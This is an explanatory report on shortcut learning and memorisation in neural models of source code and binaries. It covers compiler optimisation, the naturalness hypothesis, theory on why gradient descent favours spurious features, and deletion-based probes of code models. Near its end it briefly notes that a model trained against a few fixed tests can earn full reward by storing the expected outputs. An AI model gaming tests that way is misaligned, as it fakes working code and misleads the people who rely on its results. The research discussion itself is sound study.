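# Shortcut learning and memorised surface patterns in neural models of source code and machine code

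## Background: code, machine instructions and shortcuts

Neural models of code are machine-learning systems that take a program as input and produce a judgement or description of it. Some take source code, the text that a programmer writes, and others take machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. They summarise functions, predict what a program will output, flag security flaws, or find where each function starts in a file whose labels have been removed. Many score very well on standard tests, but the scores are hard to interpret because programs are full of surface patterns: names, common code fragments and recurring byte sequences that tend to accompany a particular behaviour. By matching these patterns, a model can often give the right answer without working out the program's semantics, meaning what the program does when it runs. Researchers treat this as shortcut learning,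 a failure known from image recognition, in which a model learns a rule that works on its test data but not elsewhere.

### From source code to machine instructions

A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into a binary, a file of bytes that encode small operations the processor can run, such as copying a number, adding, comparing, or jumping to a different instruction. The compiler drops much of what the programmer wrote because it serves only human readers. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), this includes variable names, function names, comments and much of the type information (whether a value is a whole number, say, or a piece of text). Loops and if-statements turn into jumps. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains that a record with named fields survives only as arithmetic on memory addresses, with each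 field at a constant offset. Where the source had `customer.age`, the binary has something like "the four bytes that start eight bytes after this address".

Some binaries keep a table of names and a map from instructions back to source lines. Vendors commonly strip these out before shipping, and the program runs just as well without them. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes what stripping removes. A decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into C-like code, then has to use made-up names such as `FUN_0013a1f0` and `param_1`.

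Compilers also rewrite programs to make them faster or smaller. The optimisation level controls how much they rewrite, from O0 (hardly anything) to O3 (aggressive rewriting for speed), with Os for small size. The compiler may copy a function's body into the place that calls it, so that one function in the binary contains code from several in the source. It may also repeat the body of a loop to save jumps, or delete code whose result is never used.

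Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, use a deliberately redundant addition function to show how much the optimisation level changes compiled code. Given two whole numbers, a and b, the function returns b if a is zero, a if b is zero, and a + b otherwise. At O0 the compiler translates these steps as written. At O3 it removes both tests, because adding zero changes nothing and all three branches therefore give a + b. This leaves only `lea eax, [rdi+rsi*1]`, which adds the two numbers, and `ret`, which returns to the caller.

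| | O0 | O3 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 17 | 2 |
| Opening | saves the caller's frame pointer and sets a new one (`push rbp`, `mov rbp, rsp`) | none |
| The two numbers | copied to memory and back | stay in the processor's registers |
| Tests for zero | two, each with jumps | none |
| Addition | `add` | `lea`, normally an instruction for computing addresses |

The two versions return the same number for every pair of inputs, but the only instruction they share is `ret`. A model that had learned to recognise functions by the O0 opening would find the first version and miss the second. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes compilation as many-to-one, because different source programs can compile to the same instructions. For example, a one-line function that just returns a + b could well compile to the same pair of instructions.

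From their example, Bundt and colleagues conjecture that systems trained only on bytes or instruction listings learn which sequences occur, not what they do, and so will miss the optimised version unless the training data included something similar. Adding more compiler settings to the training data helps, but there are too many combinations to cover. This conjecture is about what models learn from training. The bytes themselves fully determine the program's behaviour, since a processor must be able to run them, so experiments are needed to test whether a model can infer behaviour from bytes. Bundt and colleagues' attacks on two function detectors are one such experiment.

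### How a sequence model reads code

Most neural models of code treat a program as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. In source code the units are tokens, so `total = price + tax` has five. Identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and classes, make up almost 70% of the characters in code, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017). Programmers invent names far more freely than writers invent words, so a fixed vocabulary can't cover them all. Many models therefore split names into pieces, so that `computeTotal` becomes `compute` and `Total`. This means the model processes the English words in a name separately, along with any associations it has learned for them from other code. In binaries the units are either raw bytes or the words of a disassembly, the readable listing of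 instructions that `push` and `mov` above come from.

A neural network computes with numbers, so an embedding step first converts each unit into a list of numbers. The simplest method, one-hot encoding, represents each byte as a list of 256 numbers, with a 1 at the position for its value and 0 everywhere else. Learned embeddings give similar lists to units that appear in similar contexts. To combine the units, a recurrent network processes them one at a time and carries a running summary forward. A bidirectional recurrent network adds a second pass in the opposite direction. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, lets every position use information directly from every other position, with weights computed for each input.

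Training usually has two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. XDA, one of the two detectors that Bundt and colleagues attack, uses both. It is a transformer that takes 512 bytes of a binary at a time. In pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden bytes from their neighbours, which requires no human labels. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled binaries until it can mark each byte as the start of a function, the end of one, or neither. Most large language models instead pretrain by predicting the next token, and a user can then describe a task in a prompt without further training. Shimane and colleagues sort machine-learning work on decompilation by whether it trains a model for the task or prompts a fixed one. This distinction also matters for shortcuts, because fine-tuning exposes a model to the incidental patterns of one labelled dataset, while a prompted model keeps its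 weights, so its shortcuts must come from pretraining or the prompt.

Neither exercise refers to what a program does when it runs. That information may help to predict a hidden byte, but the neighbouring bytes are often enough.

Scoring a function detector takes some care, because nearly every byte is neither a start nor an end. Take a binary of 50,000 bytes with 100 functions in it. A useless model that never reports a start is right about starts on 99.8% of the bytes. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of detections that are right, and recall, the share of true cases found. If a detector reports 80 starts and 60 of them are real, its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

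F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two. A model that marks every byte as a function start has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.002. The ordinary average would be about 0.5, while F1 is about 0.004. Bundt and colleagues point out that false positives (wrong detections) wear out the analyst who has to check them, and false negatives (missed functions) leave blind spots where an attacker can hide code.

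### Syntax, semantics and renaming

Syntax is the written form of a program, and the size of a change in syntax doesn't indicate how much the semantics change. For example, swapping the two arguments of a function call barely alters the text but can change the result entirely, while compiling the addition function at O3 instead of O0 alters almost every instruction without changing the result.

A semantics-preserving transformation changes how a program is written but not what it does. The simplest is consistent renaming, which replaces every occurrence of a name with the same new name. For example, a function `average(prices)` that sums a list and divides by its length still computes the average if it is renamed `f0(v0)` or even `longest_word(prices)`. Obfuscation combines renaming with heavier rewriting to make code hard to understand.

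According to Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), renaming is safe if it covers the definition of a name and every reference to it, and leaves the operations, literal values, control flow, data flow and interactions with surrounding code unchanged. A new name does change behaviour when a program looks a function up by name at run time or exposes the name to other software. Names that a snippet uses without defining are a harder case. If a fragment calls `sort_descending` and the definition is in another file, the name is the only evidence of what the call does, so it is not a mistake for a model to rely on it.

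*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic perturbation" for an edit that changes a program's behaviour but keeps most of its text, such as altering a constant or a loop limit. A model that tracks program semantics should keep its answer when an edit preserves behaviour, and change it when the edit alters the correct answer. Much of the experimental work on shortcuts in code relies on this expectation.

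Renaming identifiers is a clean test for shortcut learning only when the correct answer depends solely on what the code does. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, describe code as having two channels: structure, which defines behaviour, and naming, which conveys the code's purpose to human readers. A line that multiplies a number by 0.2 might compute a tax or a tip, and only the names show which. If a model summarises code less well after renaming, it may simply have lost information it needed. If it predicts the program's output less well, that is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the output doesn't depend on the names.

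### The naturalness hypothesis

Names and habits carry real information, and much of machine learning on code depends on it. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) conjectured that programming languages allow almost anything, but the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, so statistics can predict them. They tested this with n-gram models, which use counts to estimate the next token from the few tokens before it. To estimate how likely a fourth token is after three given ones, the model divides the number of times all four occur in sequence by the number of times the first three do.

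Their yardstick was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

A value of 3 bits means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2³ = 8 equally likely tokens. On English text, the figure fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model used more context. On ten Java projects it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits. A good part of this regularity comes from the vocabulary and habits of each project, not just from Java having a simpler grammar than English. Hindle and colleagues checked this by training on one project and testing on the other nine, and each project was always easier to predict from its own code than from another's.

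Allamanis and colleagues later gave the idea its standard form, the naturalness hypothesis. It holds that software is a form of human communication, that large collections of software have statistics like those of natural language, and that tools can use those statistics.

Most of what is hard to predict in human-written code seems to be which name or value comes next, according to more recent measurements. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) trained n-gram models on human-written functions from thousands of repositories. Their figures are not comparable with Hindle's, which come from within single projects. Human Python measured 5.06 bits per token, equivalent to a choice among about 33 equally likely tokens. When they replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder for its role, such as "function" or "parameter", the figure dropped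 to about 0.95 bits, roughly a coin toss. In C it dropped from 4.61 to about 0.85. Part of the drop occurs because placeholders leave far fewer tokens to choose from. Still, a model that trains by predicting tokens gains a lot from learning how names go together.

Human programmers also use names to understand code, and Shen and colleagues treat the information in names as often useful rather than spurious by default. The problem arises when a model keeps relying on a name that no longer fits the code.

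### Shortcuts, core features and spurious features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing once the shapes move to other corners, because it learned position and ignored shape. Position, shape and the number of white pixels could each solve the training task, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Networks can learn shortcuts from photographs too. One that has mostly seen cows on grass may fail to recognise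 a cow on a beach.

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts between plain overfitting and the solution that the designers had in mind:

| What the model has learned | Training data | New data of the same kind | Data of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | right | wrong | wrong |
| Shortcut | right | right | wrong |
| Intended solution | right | right | right |

Researchers usually test a model by splitting one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, which fills in only the first two columns. Telling a shortcut from the intended solution requires a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

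Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. They split the input into a core feature and a spurious feature and call the right answer y. The definition has two conditions:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

The spurious feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides, but only in the training data. Suppose a vulnerability detector, a model that labels code as containing a security flaw or not, is given a function that copies data without an obvious length check. This core feature doesn't settle whether the function is vulnerable, because the check may happen elsewhere. If 80% of such functions in the training data are vulnerable when `legacy` appears in the name and 40% when it does not, the name is a spurious feature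 that helps prediction. If the share is 60% either way in the code that the detector is later used on, the name no longer helps, and a detector that still uses it has learned a shortcut.

The definition requires a core feature that leaves some doubt about the answer. The full text of a deterministic program and its input together determine the output, so a variable's name could never add anything for an ideal reader. The definition therefore applies to such programs only if "core feature" means what a model actually extracts from the program's structure, which is always incomplete. The definition also makes "spurious" relative to a pair of datasets, since the same name can be a reliable cue in well-kept source code and a spurious feature in an obfuscated copy.

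Tanaka and colleagues study a different problem, predicting which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical function, but their test has the same logic as renaming. They stretch the function's values while preserving their order. The two algorithms use only the order, so they behave exactly as before. A model with access to all the usual features scored an R² of 0.85 on the original functions (1 is perfect prediction) and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 on both. An ordinary test would include only the original functions, so the model with the shortcut would look much better.

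### Memorisation, and how it joins with shortcuts

Memorisation means storing particular training examples, or their answers, instead of learning a rule that covers new cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) defines it loosely as training that leads a model to give unusually high probability to specific sequences from its training data. Under another common definition, which *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) traces to work on privacy, a model has memorised an example if removing that example from the training set would change the resulting model substantially. Some memorisation may be useful, particularly for rare cases that no general rule covers.

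A model can apply a shortcut to programs it has not seen, whereas it can use a memorised answer to a published exercise only on that exercise. For example, a model might predict that any function with `max` in its name returns the largest element, which is wrong whenever the function's body does something else.

Experiments do not always separate memorisation from shortcut learning. Djiré and colleagues define a model's "memorization advantage" as the gap |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|, where x is an input from the training data, y is its answer, and x′ is a close variant that the model has not seen. A large gap suggests that the model depended on the exact wording of x, but they acknowledge that it may also reflect missing knowledge. If x′ was made by changing a name in x, a model that used the name as a shortcut would show the same gap.

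Surface patterns and memorisation can also work together, as when a familiar name triggers recall of a memorised answer. Le and colleagues tested for this in execution prediction, where a model must state a program's output on a given input without running it. They took programs from public benchmarks, wrote new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so on 13 samples from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems. The count fell to 5 when they replaced the names in the programs with strings that are hard to tell apart, and to 2 when they used misleading names. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These numbers are small, and DeepSeek V3 gave no old outputs on the same benchmark, so the effect occurs in some models but not all. Where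 it does occur, a model that has recalled a memorised answer can look as if it had followed the program through.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a second way that shortcut learning and memorisation can combine, during training. The network relies on the spurious feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions from details peculiar to each. Once its training error has fallen to zero, nothing in the training pushes it towards the core feature.

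## Theory: why training can favour surface patterns

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program measures the loss, a number that rises when the model gives low probability to the right answers. It calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The size of each step depends on the errors that remain. Once the model has learned a feature that removes most of the errors, which in code may well be a name, the steps become small and further training does little to teach it other features.

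### A worked example

Suppose a vulnerability detector must answer yes or no, coded as y = +1 or −1. A spurious feature s, such as whether a certain word appears in the function's name, also takes the values +1 and −1, and it agrees with y in 95% of training cases. A core feature, which depends on what the function does, would give the right answer every time but is harder to extract. A logistic model that uses only s gives the right answer this probability:

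P(y | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·s·y))

At first w is 0, every probability is one half, and the loss per case is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms). Training raises w until the model's confidence matches the 95% agreement rate. At that point e^w = 0.95/0.05 = 19, so w = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, and the loss is

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.1985

The model has removed 71% of the loss without using the function's body at all.

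Each case contributes to the gradient in proportion to its remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This error starts at 0.5 for every case. Once the model has learned s, the error is 0.05 where s agrees with the label and 0.95 in the exceptions, an average of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. This average is also the gradient on the weight of a perfect core feature, so that gradient is now 19% of its initial value. The exceptions contribute half of it, although they are only one case in twenty.

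If s becomes a coin flip at deployment, accuracy falls to 50% and the loss rises to about 1.52. That is worse than guessing, which costs 0.693, because the model is as confident as before and wrong half the time. The same arithmetic for other shares of exceptions gives:

| Exceptions in training | Weight on s | Share of loss removed | Gradient left for the core feature | Loss if s becomes a coin flip |
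|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 92% | 0.020 | 2.31 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 71% | 0.095 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 28% | 0.320 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.69 |

The example works only because the core feature is harder to extract. If both features were plain inputs of the same size, the starting gradient would be 0.5 on the core feature and 0.45 on s, and the model would learn the core feature at least as fast. A gradient of 0.095 is also not zero, so with enough further training one might expect the model to learn the core feature from the exceptions anyway.

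### Why the exceptions may not help

The exceptions push the model towards anything that helps classify them correctly, which need not be the core feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a case very close to the one above. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training cases, and the core feature was a single input equal to the label. They made the spurious input ten times larger, which multiplies its gradient by ten, and added 298 inputs of random noise.

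A logistic model trained on these data reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stopped early. On test data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%. It had used the spurious feature to classify the training examples where that feature matched the label, and had used the noise to, in effect, memorise the exceptions one by one.

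Many solutions can fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent favours some over others. When a linear rule can separate the two classes completely, training on this loss tends towards the rule that gets every case right by a set margin with the smallest weights overall. The spurious feature needs only a small weight because its input is large, and with hundreds of noise inputs, small weights are also enough to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that this rule depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the spurious input is large enough and there is enough noise.

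The spurious feature here adds nothing beyond what the core feature provides, so it falls outside Tanaka and colleagues' definition. The same is true of variable names in execution prediction.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that strengthening the stronger of two features lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their proof assumes two classes, a slight coupling between the features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal axis alone could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not change this.

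### The XOR model

The core feature in these examples is still a single quantity, whereas a program's behaviour usually depends on combinations of features. For example, `return a if a > b else b` returns the larger of two numbers. Changing `>` to `<` makes it return the smaller, and so does swapping the two results. Making both changes restores the larger. If all four versions were equally common, neither the comparison sign nor the order of the results would predict on its own which number is returned. This kind of relation is called an exclusive or (XOR). A name like `larger` would let a model predict the result from a single token.

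LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse training on data where a shortcut also predicts the label. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1, and the label is the XOR of the first two. The third value is a spurious feature that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of cases, and the remaining values are noise. The model is a two-layer network in which both layers learn, and each training step uses a fresh batch of examples.

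They prove that, with probability close to 1, the network ends up following the spurious feature almost completely. Its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and at most d^(−C) on the exceptions, for a large constant C. When d is large, these bounds are nearly 100% and nearly 0%. This holds after roughly as many steps as the same kind of network takes to learn XOR without a spurious feature.

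The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a large head start because it correlates with the label on its own, and the network's answer soon depends only on the third value. In the second, the network gets the majority of cases right by a growing margin. The growth of the XOR feature shrinks exponentially with that margin, so learning the spurious feature now suppresses learning of the XOR feature.

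The theorem has a demanding condition: λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions has to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. A fixed 5% falls outside it. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit, and both point the other way. The spurious feature stops growing when the margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which for 5% is ln 19, the same value as in the worked example. The XOR feature then grows at a rate of

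2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This comes to 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. A stronger spurious correlation therefore delays learning of the core feature, by a factor of about twenty between 5% and 0.1% exceptions. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned XOR but also kept the spurious feature in a separate group of units.

The proof covers two-layer networks with inputs of +1 and −1 and one feature of each kind. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that extending it to three or more layers would be difficult. Code models have many more layers and many competing features.

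### Simplicity bias and later corrections

Researchers first used the idea that networks favour simple rules to explain why networks generalise well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined the harm this preference can do. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. They proved that training a one-hidden-layer network on a stylised dataset puts nearly all the weight on a feature that needs one straight piece and almost none on an equally predictive feature that needs more.

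Their best-known experiment joined two pictures into one. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat with a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Yet after four standard image networks were trained on the joined pictures, replacing the photograph with a random one did not change their answers. In another test, a simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while several complex features each gave 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they learned the complex ones easily once the simple one was removed.

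Later work has qualified this picture, partly because the meaning of "simple" is unclear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, avoids the word and instead distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it matches the label) from its availability (how easily a network can learn to use it). A function's name is plausibly a very available feature, since it occupies a token or two in a fixed place.

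The strength of the bias also depends on the architecture. Paren trained small transformers and plain feed-forward networks on parity features, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. XOR is the two-bit case. The transformers handled noisy labels better than the feed-forward networks but had more trouble with complex features.

The same experiments show that shortcuts can make it much harder for a network to learn a feature that it could otherwise learn. Both architectures reliably learned a parity feature spread over 16 bits from 8,000 examples when it was the only feature. Paren then added five easier features, each right only 60% of the time. With the same number of examples and ten times as many training steps, both architectures struggled to use a perfectly predictive feature of 10 bits or more, unless the easy features were only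 two bits long. They still fitted about 99.9% of the training examples.

Shah and colleagues' result with the joined pictures may also reflect ordinary training more than the limits of what networks can represent. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the test with a method that treats a network's leading components as its most important features, and finds networks that do use the photograph.

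The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections that the rule leaves to make:

total cost = length of the rule + N × average correction per example

where N is the number of examples. A short, imperfect rule wins while N is small, and a longer, better one wins once the savings on corrections pay for its length. In the worked example above, using s alone costs 0.286 bits of correction per case. If the perfect core rule took 1,000 bits more to describe, it would become the cheaper choice after about 3,500 cases. With 1% of exceptions instead of 5%, it would take about 12,400.

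Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks. The dataset sizes at which real networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes, though the networks shifted gradually instead of making the predicted jump. More data did not always help, because past a second threshold the networks moved from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which were more predictive in training but useless elsewhere. With more data, a code model might similarly move from crude name cues to the function's behaviour (the counterpart of the digit's shape), and then to subtle signs of which project the function came from.

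### Names, behaviour and undecidability

Surface patterns in code, unlike those in these artificial datasets, are there on purpose. Programmers choose names to describe behaviour, so names correlate strongly with behaviour and exceptions are rare in well-kept code, which corresponds to a small λ in the XOR model. The correlation also holds in most of the data a model will be given, including ordinary test sets.

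The core feature has a difficulty that training cannot remove. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt.

No checker can always tell whether a program returns 0 for every input, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, one could write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns 0. Q returns 0 for every input exactly when P halts on x, so the checker's answer for Q would also settle whether P halts. A similar construction works for security flaws. If Q instead writes past the end of an array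 after running P, and P contains no such write itself, the write happens only if P halts.

A neural network is an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it as it does to a compiler or a conventional analysis tool. All of them must approximate, which means they miss some cases, raise false alarms or decline to answer. But an approximation need not rely on names, and a tool that tracks how values flow through a program ignores them. The theorem also concerns all possible programs, while many particular programs are easy to analyse. For example, predicting the output of a program that is known to finish within a second is decidable, since one can run it. Undecidability therefore does not explain why a model fails on a ten-line function after someone renames its variables.

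### Parallel solutions in transformers

A program runs one step at a time, and a loop may take thousands of steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often a few dozen, and must produce each answer in one pass through them unless it writes out intermediate work. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how such a network can follow a long computation.

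They use "shortcut" in a different sense from the one used so far. It refers to a network that reproduces a computation of T steps with far fewer than T layers, and such a network can be perfectly correct. The computations are those of finite automata, machines with a finite set of states whose next state depends on the current state and the input. One example is a flag that flips whenever a 1 arrives. Following it step by step through 100 inputs takes 100 updates, but a single transformer layer can get the same result by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd.

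Liu and colleagues proved that a network can simulate T steps of any automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T. Each input acts as a rule for moving from one state to the next. The network can combine neighbouring rules in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which covers 100 steps in seven rounds. For a large class called solvable automata, the number of layers need not grow with T. For the rest it must grow, unless two classes of circuits that theorists expect to be different are the same.

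These constructions are exact, and trained networks are close to exact on familiar data. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 inputs. The networks were brittle on unfamiliar data. In the flag example, training sequences contained ones and zeros with equal probability, so nearly all had between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell as the share of ones in the test sequences moved away from a half, and it fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to count the ones and then look up whether the count was odd, but had seen too few examples of the unusual counts. A partly learned parallel solution is thus also a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because it relies on an intermediate quantity, the count, that works only in a familiar range.

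Recurrent networks, which update a state at each step, kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did transformers that learned to write down each intermediate state and give recent ones more weight. The transformer result is relevant to current language models because many of them write out reasoning before they answer and so are not confined to a single pass.

The step from automata to programs is large. Any program with limited memory is a finite automaton, but a single 32-bit variable gives it more than four billion states. The width of the logarithmic construction grows with the square of that number. Each network in the experiments also learned one fixed automaton, whereas a code model is given a new program each time.

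### From theory to an actual code model

None of these experiments trained a model on code. They show that gradient descent can settle on a surface pattern even when a better rule is available and the network can represent it. Whether a given code model has done so depends on quantities the theory takes as given, such as how often names and behaviour disagree in its training data and how hard the behaviour is for its architecture to learn. Pretraining changes this difficulty. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned part of what complex rules require, and so can adopt them with less labelled data. A high score combined with a strong correlation in the data is a reason to test for a shortcut, but doesn't establish that the model uses one.

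According to the theory, the most direct way to push a model towards the core feature should be to train it on more hard examples, in which the name and the behaviour disagree. In the worked example, raising their share from 5% to 20% more than triples the gradient left for the core feature, and at 50% the name becomes useless. The hard examples must be varied enough, or the model can memorise them separately, as Puli and colleagues' model did with its exceptions.

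More diverse data should have a similar effect, though extra copies of the same code would not. The model also needs enough training steps to benefit from the diversity. With a fixed number of steps, Paren's transformer scored 76% on an 18-bit parity feature after training on 8,000 distinct examples, but 50%, no better than chance, after training on 80,000. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it scored 100% with the larger set.

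A third possibility is to base the reward on execution. If a training program runs the code that a model writes, or checks a predicted output against the real one, the model gets no reward for a plausible name unless the behaviour is right. However, a model that writes code for a few fixed tests can get full reward by storing the expected outputs, so the tests need to include inputs that it has not seen.

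## Deletion and attribution: which parts of a program a prediction uses

Researchers can look for shortcuts in a trained model by deleting parts of a program and checking whether the prediction changes. If a model still names a function correctly after most of the body has been removed, it did not need the deleted code for that answer. Attribution methods leave the program whole and calculate how much each token or byte contributed to the output. Most of the deletion studies date from 2020 to 2023 and tested small networks trained for a single task, so their results may not hold for current language models.

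### Input reduction, step by step

Input reduction automates the deletions. It uses an algorithm called delta debugging, which, as Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, programmers first used to shrink long web pages that crashed the Mozilla browser. Applied to a model of code, it works like this:

1. Cut the program into two pieces and give the model each piece alone. If one of them keeps the prediction, throw away the rest and start again with that piece.
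2. Otherwise, delete each piece in turn from the whole. If the prediction survives a deletion, make the deletion permanent and continue with what remains.
3. If nothing works, cut the program into smaller pieces and try again. Stop when the pieces are single tokens and every deletion changes the prediction.

Rabin (2022), in *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models*, gives a three-statement function that exchanges two numbers. Code2Vec, a 2019 network that predicts a method's name from its body, names it `swap` with a probability of 95%. Suppose the function also increments a counter:

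```
int temp = a;   // 1
a = b;          // 2
b = temp;       // 3
count++;        // 4
```

Take an imaginary model that answers `swap` whenever statements 1 and 3 are present. With whole statements as the smallest pieces, the reduction runs as follows:

| Statements left | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | neither half gives `swap` |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | no statement works alone; deleting 1 fails, deleting 2 works |
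| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | no statement works alone; deleting 1 or 3 fails, deleting 4 works |
| 1, 3 | 2 | neither statement works alone, so the reduction stops |

The remaining code copies `a` into `b` and leaves `a` unchanged, so it no longer swaps the two values. A model that still predicts `swap` has matched a familiar pair of statements without tracking the values.

### How far programs shrink

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, reduced the input programs of four networks. Code2Vec and its successor Code2Seq predicted the names of Java methods. A recurrent network and a six-layer transformer were used to find variable misuse in Python, a bug in which the programmer has written one variable where another belongs. Their task was to locate the wrong variable and a correct replacement.

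For correct predictions, the procedure removed on average 62% of the removable tokens for Code2Vec and 61% for Code2Seq, which are the naming models, and 94% for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer, which are the misuse models. These percentages are not directly comparable between the two tasks. The naming models accept only code that parses, so the procedure had to keep some brackets and keywords. The misuse models accept any sequence of tokens, but the procedure had to keep all the variables because each was a possible answer.

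One of the Java methods, `onCreate`, sets up a screen in an Android app. Its body calls the parent class's own `onCreate` and then loads a screen layout. For this method, Rabin and colleagues deleted single characters. Code2Vec still gave the correct name a probability of 0.98 after the layout's name had been deleted and `super`, the keyword for the parent class, had been shortened to `s`. When only `s.onCreate()` remained in the body, the probability was 0.79. The model needed only the name itself, which it could copy from the body, whereas a programmer might work it out from the inheritance or from Android conventions.

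The variable-misuse example is weaker evidence of shortcut learning. The function `modified_time` receives a file's `name`, but passes the variable `mtime` to a call that should receive `name`. The fragment left for the recurrent network was mainly this faulty call, while the transformer's was mainly a later line that assigns a value to `mtime`, which is odd for a variable already in use. This fits the two designs, since recurrent networks rely more on nearby tokens and transformers can combine distant ones. Both fragments are evidence of the real bug. A prediction can have a good basis even if it depends on a small part of a program, so the percentage removed does not by itself measure shortcut learning.

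Deletion shrank programs by 65% on average when the prediction was wrong and by 63% when it was right, so the size of the remaining fragment is not a guide to whether the prediction is correct.

### Whether the fragment contains the right evidence

Suneja and colleagues deleted code from functions that a vulnerability detector had correctly flagged, then used Infer, a conventional analysis tool, to check whether the original flaw was still there. They accepted only reduced versions that compiled and contained no new bugs. If the flaw is gone and the detector still reports one, it must be responding to something else in the remaining code.

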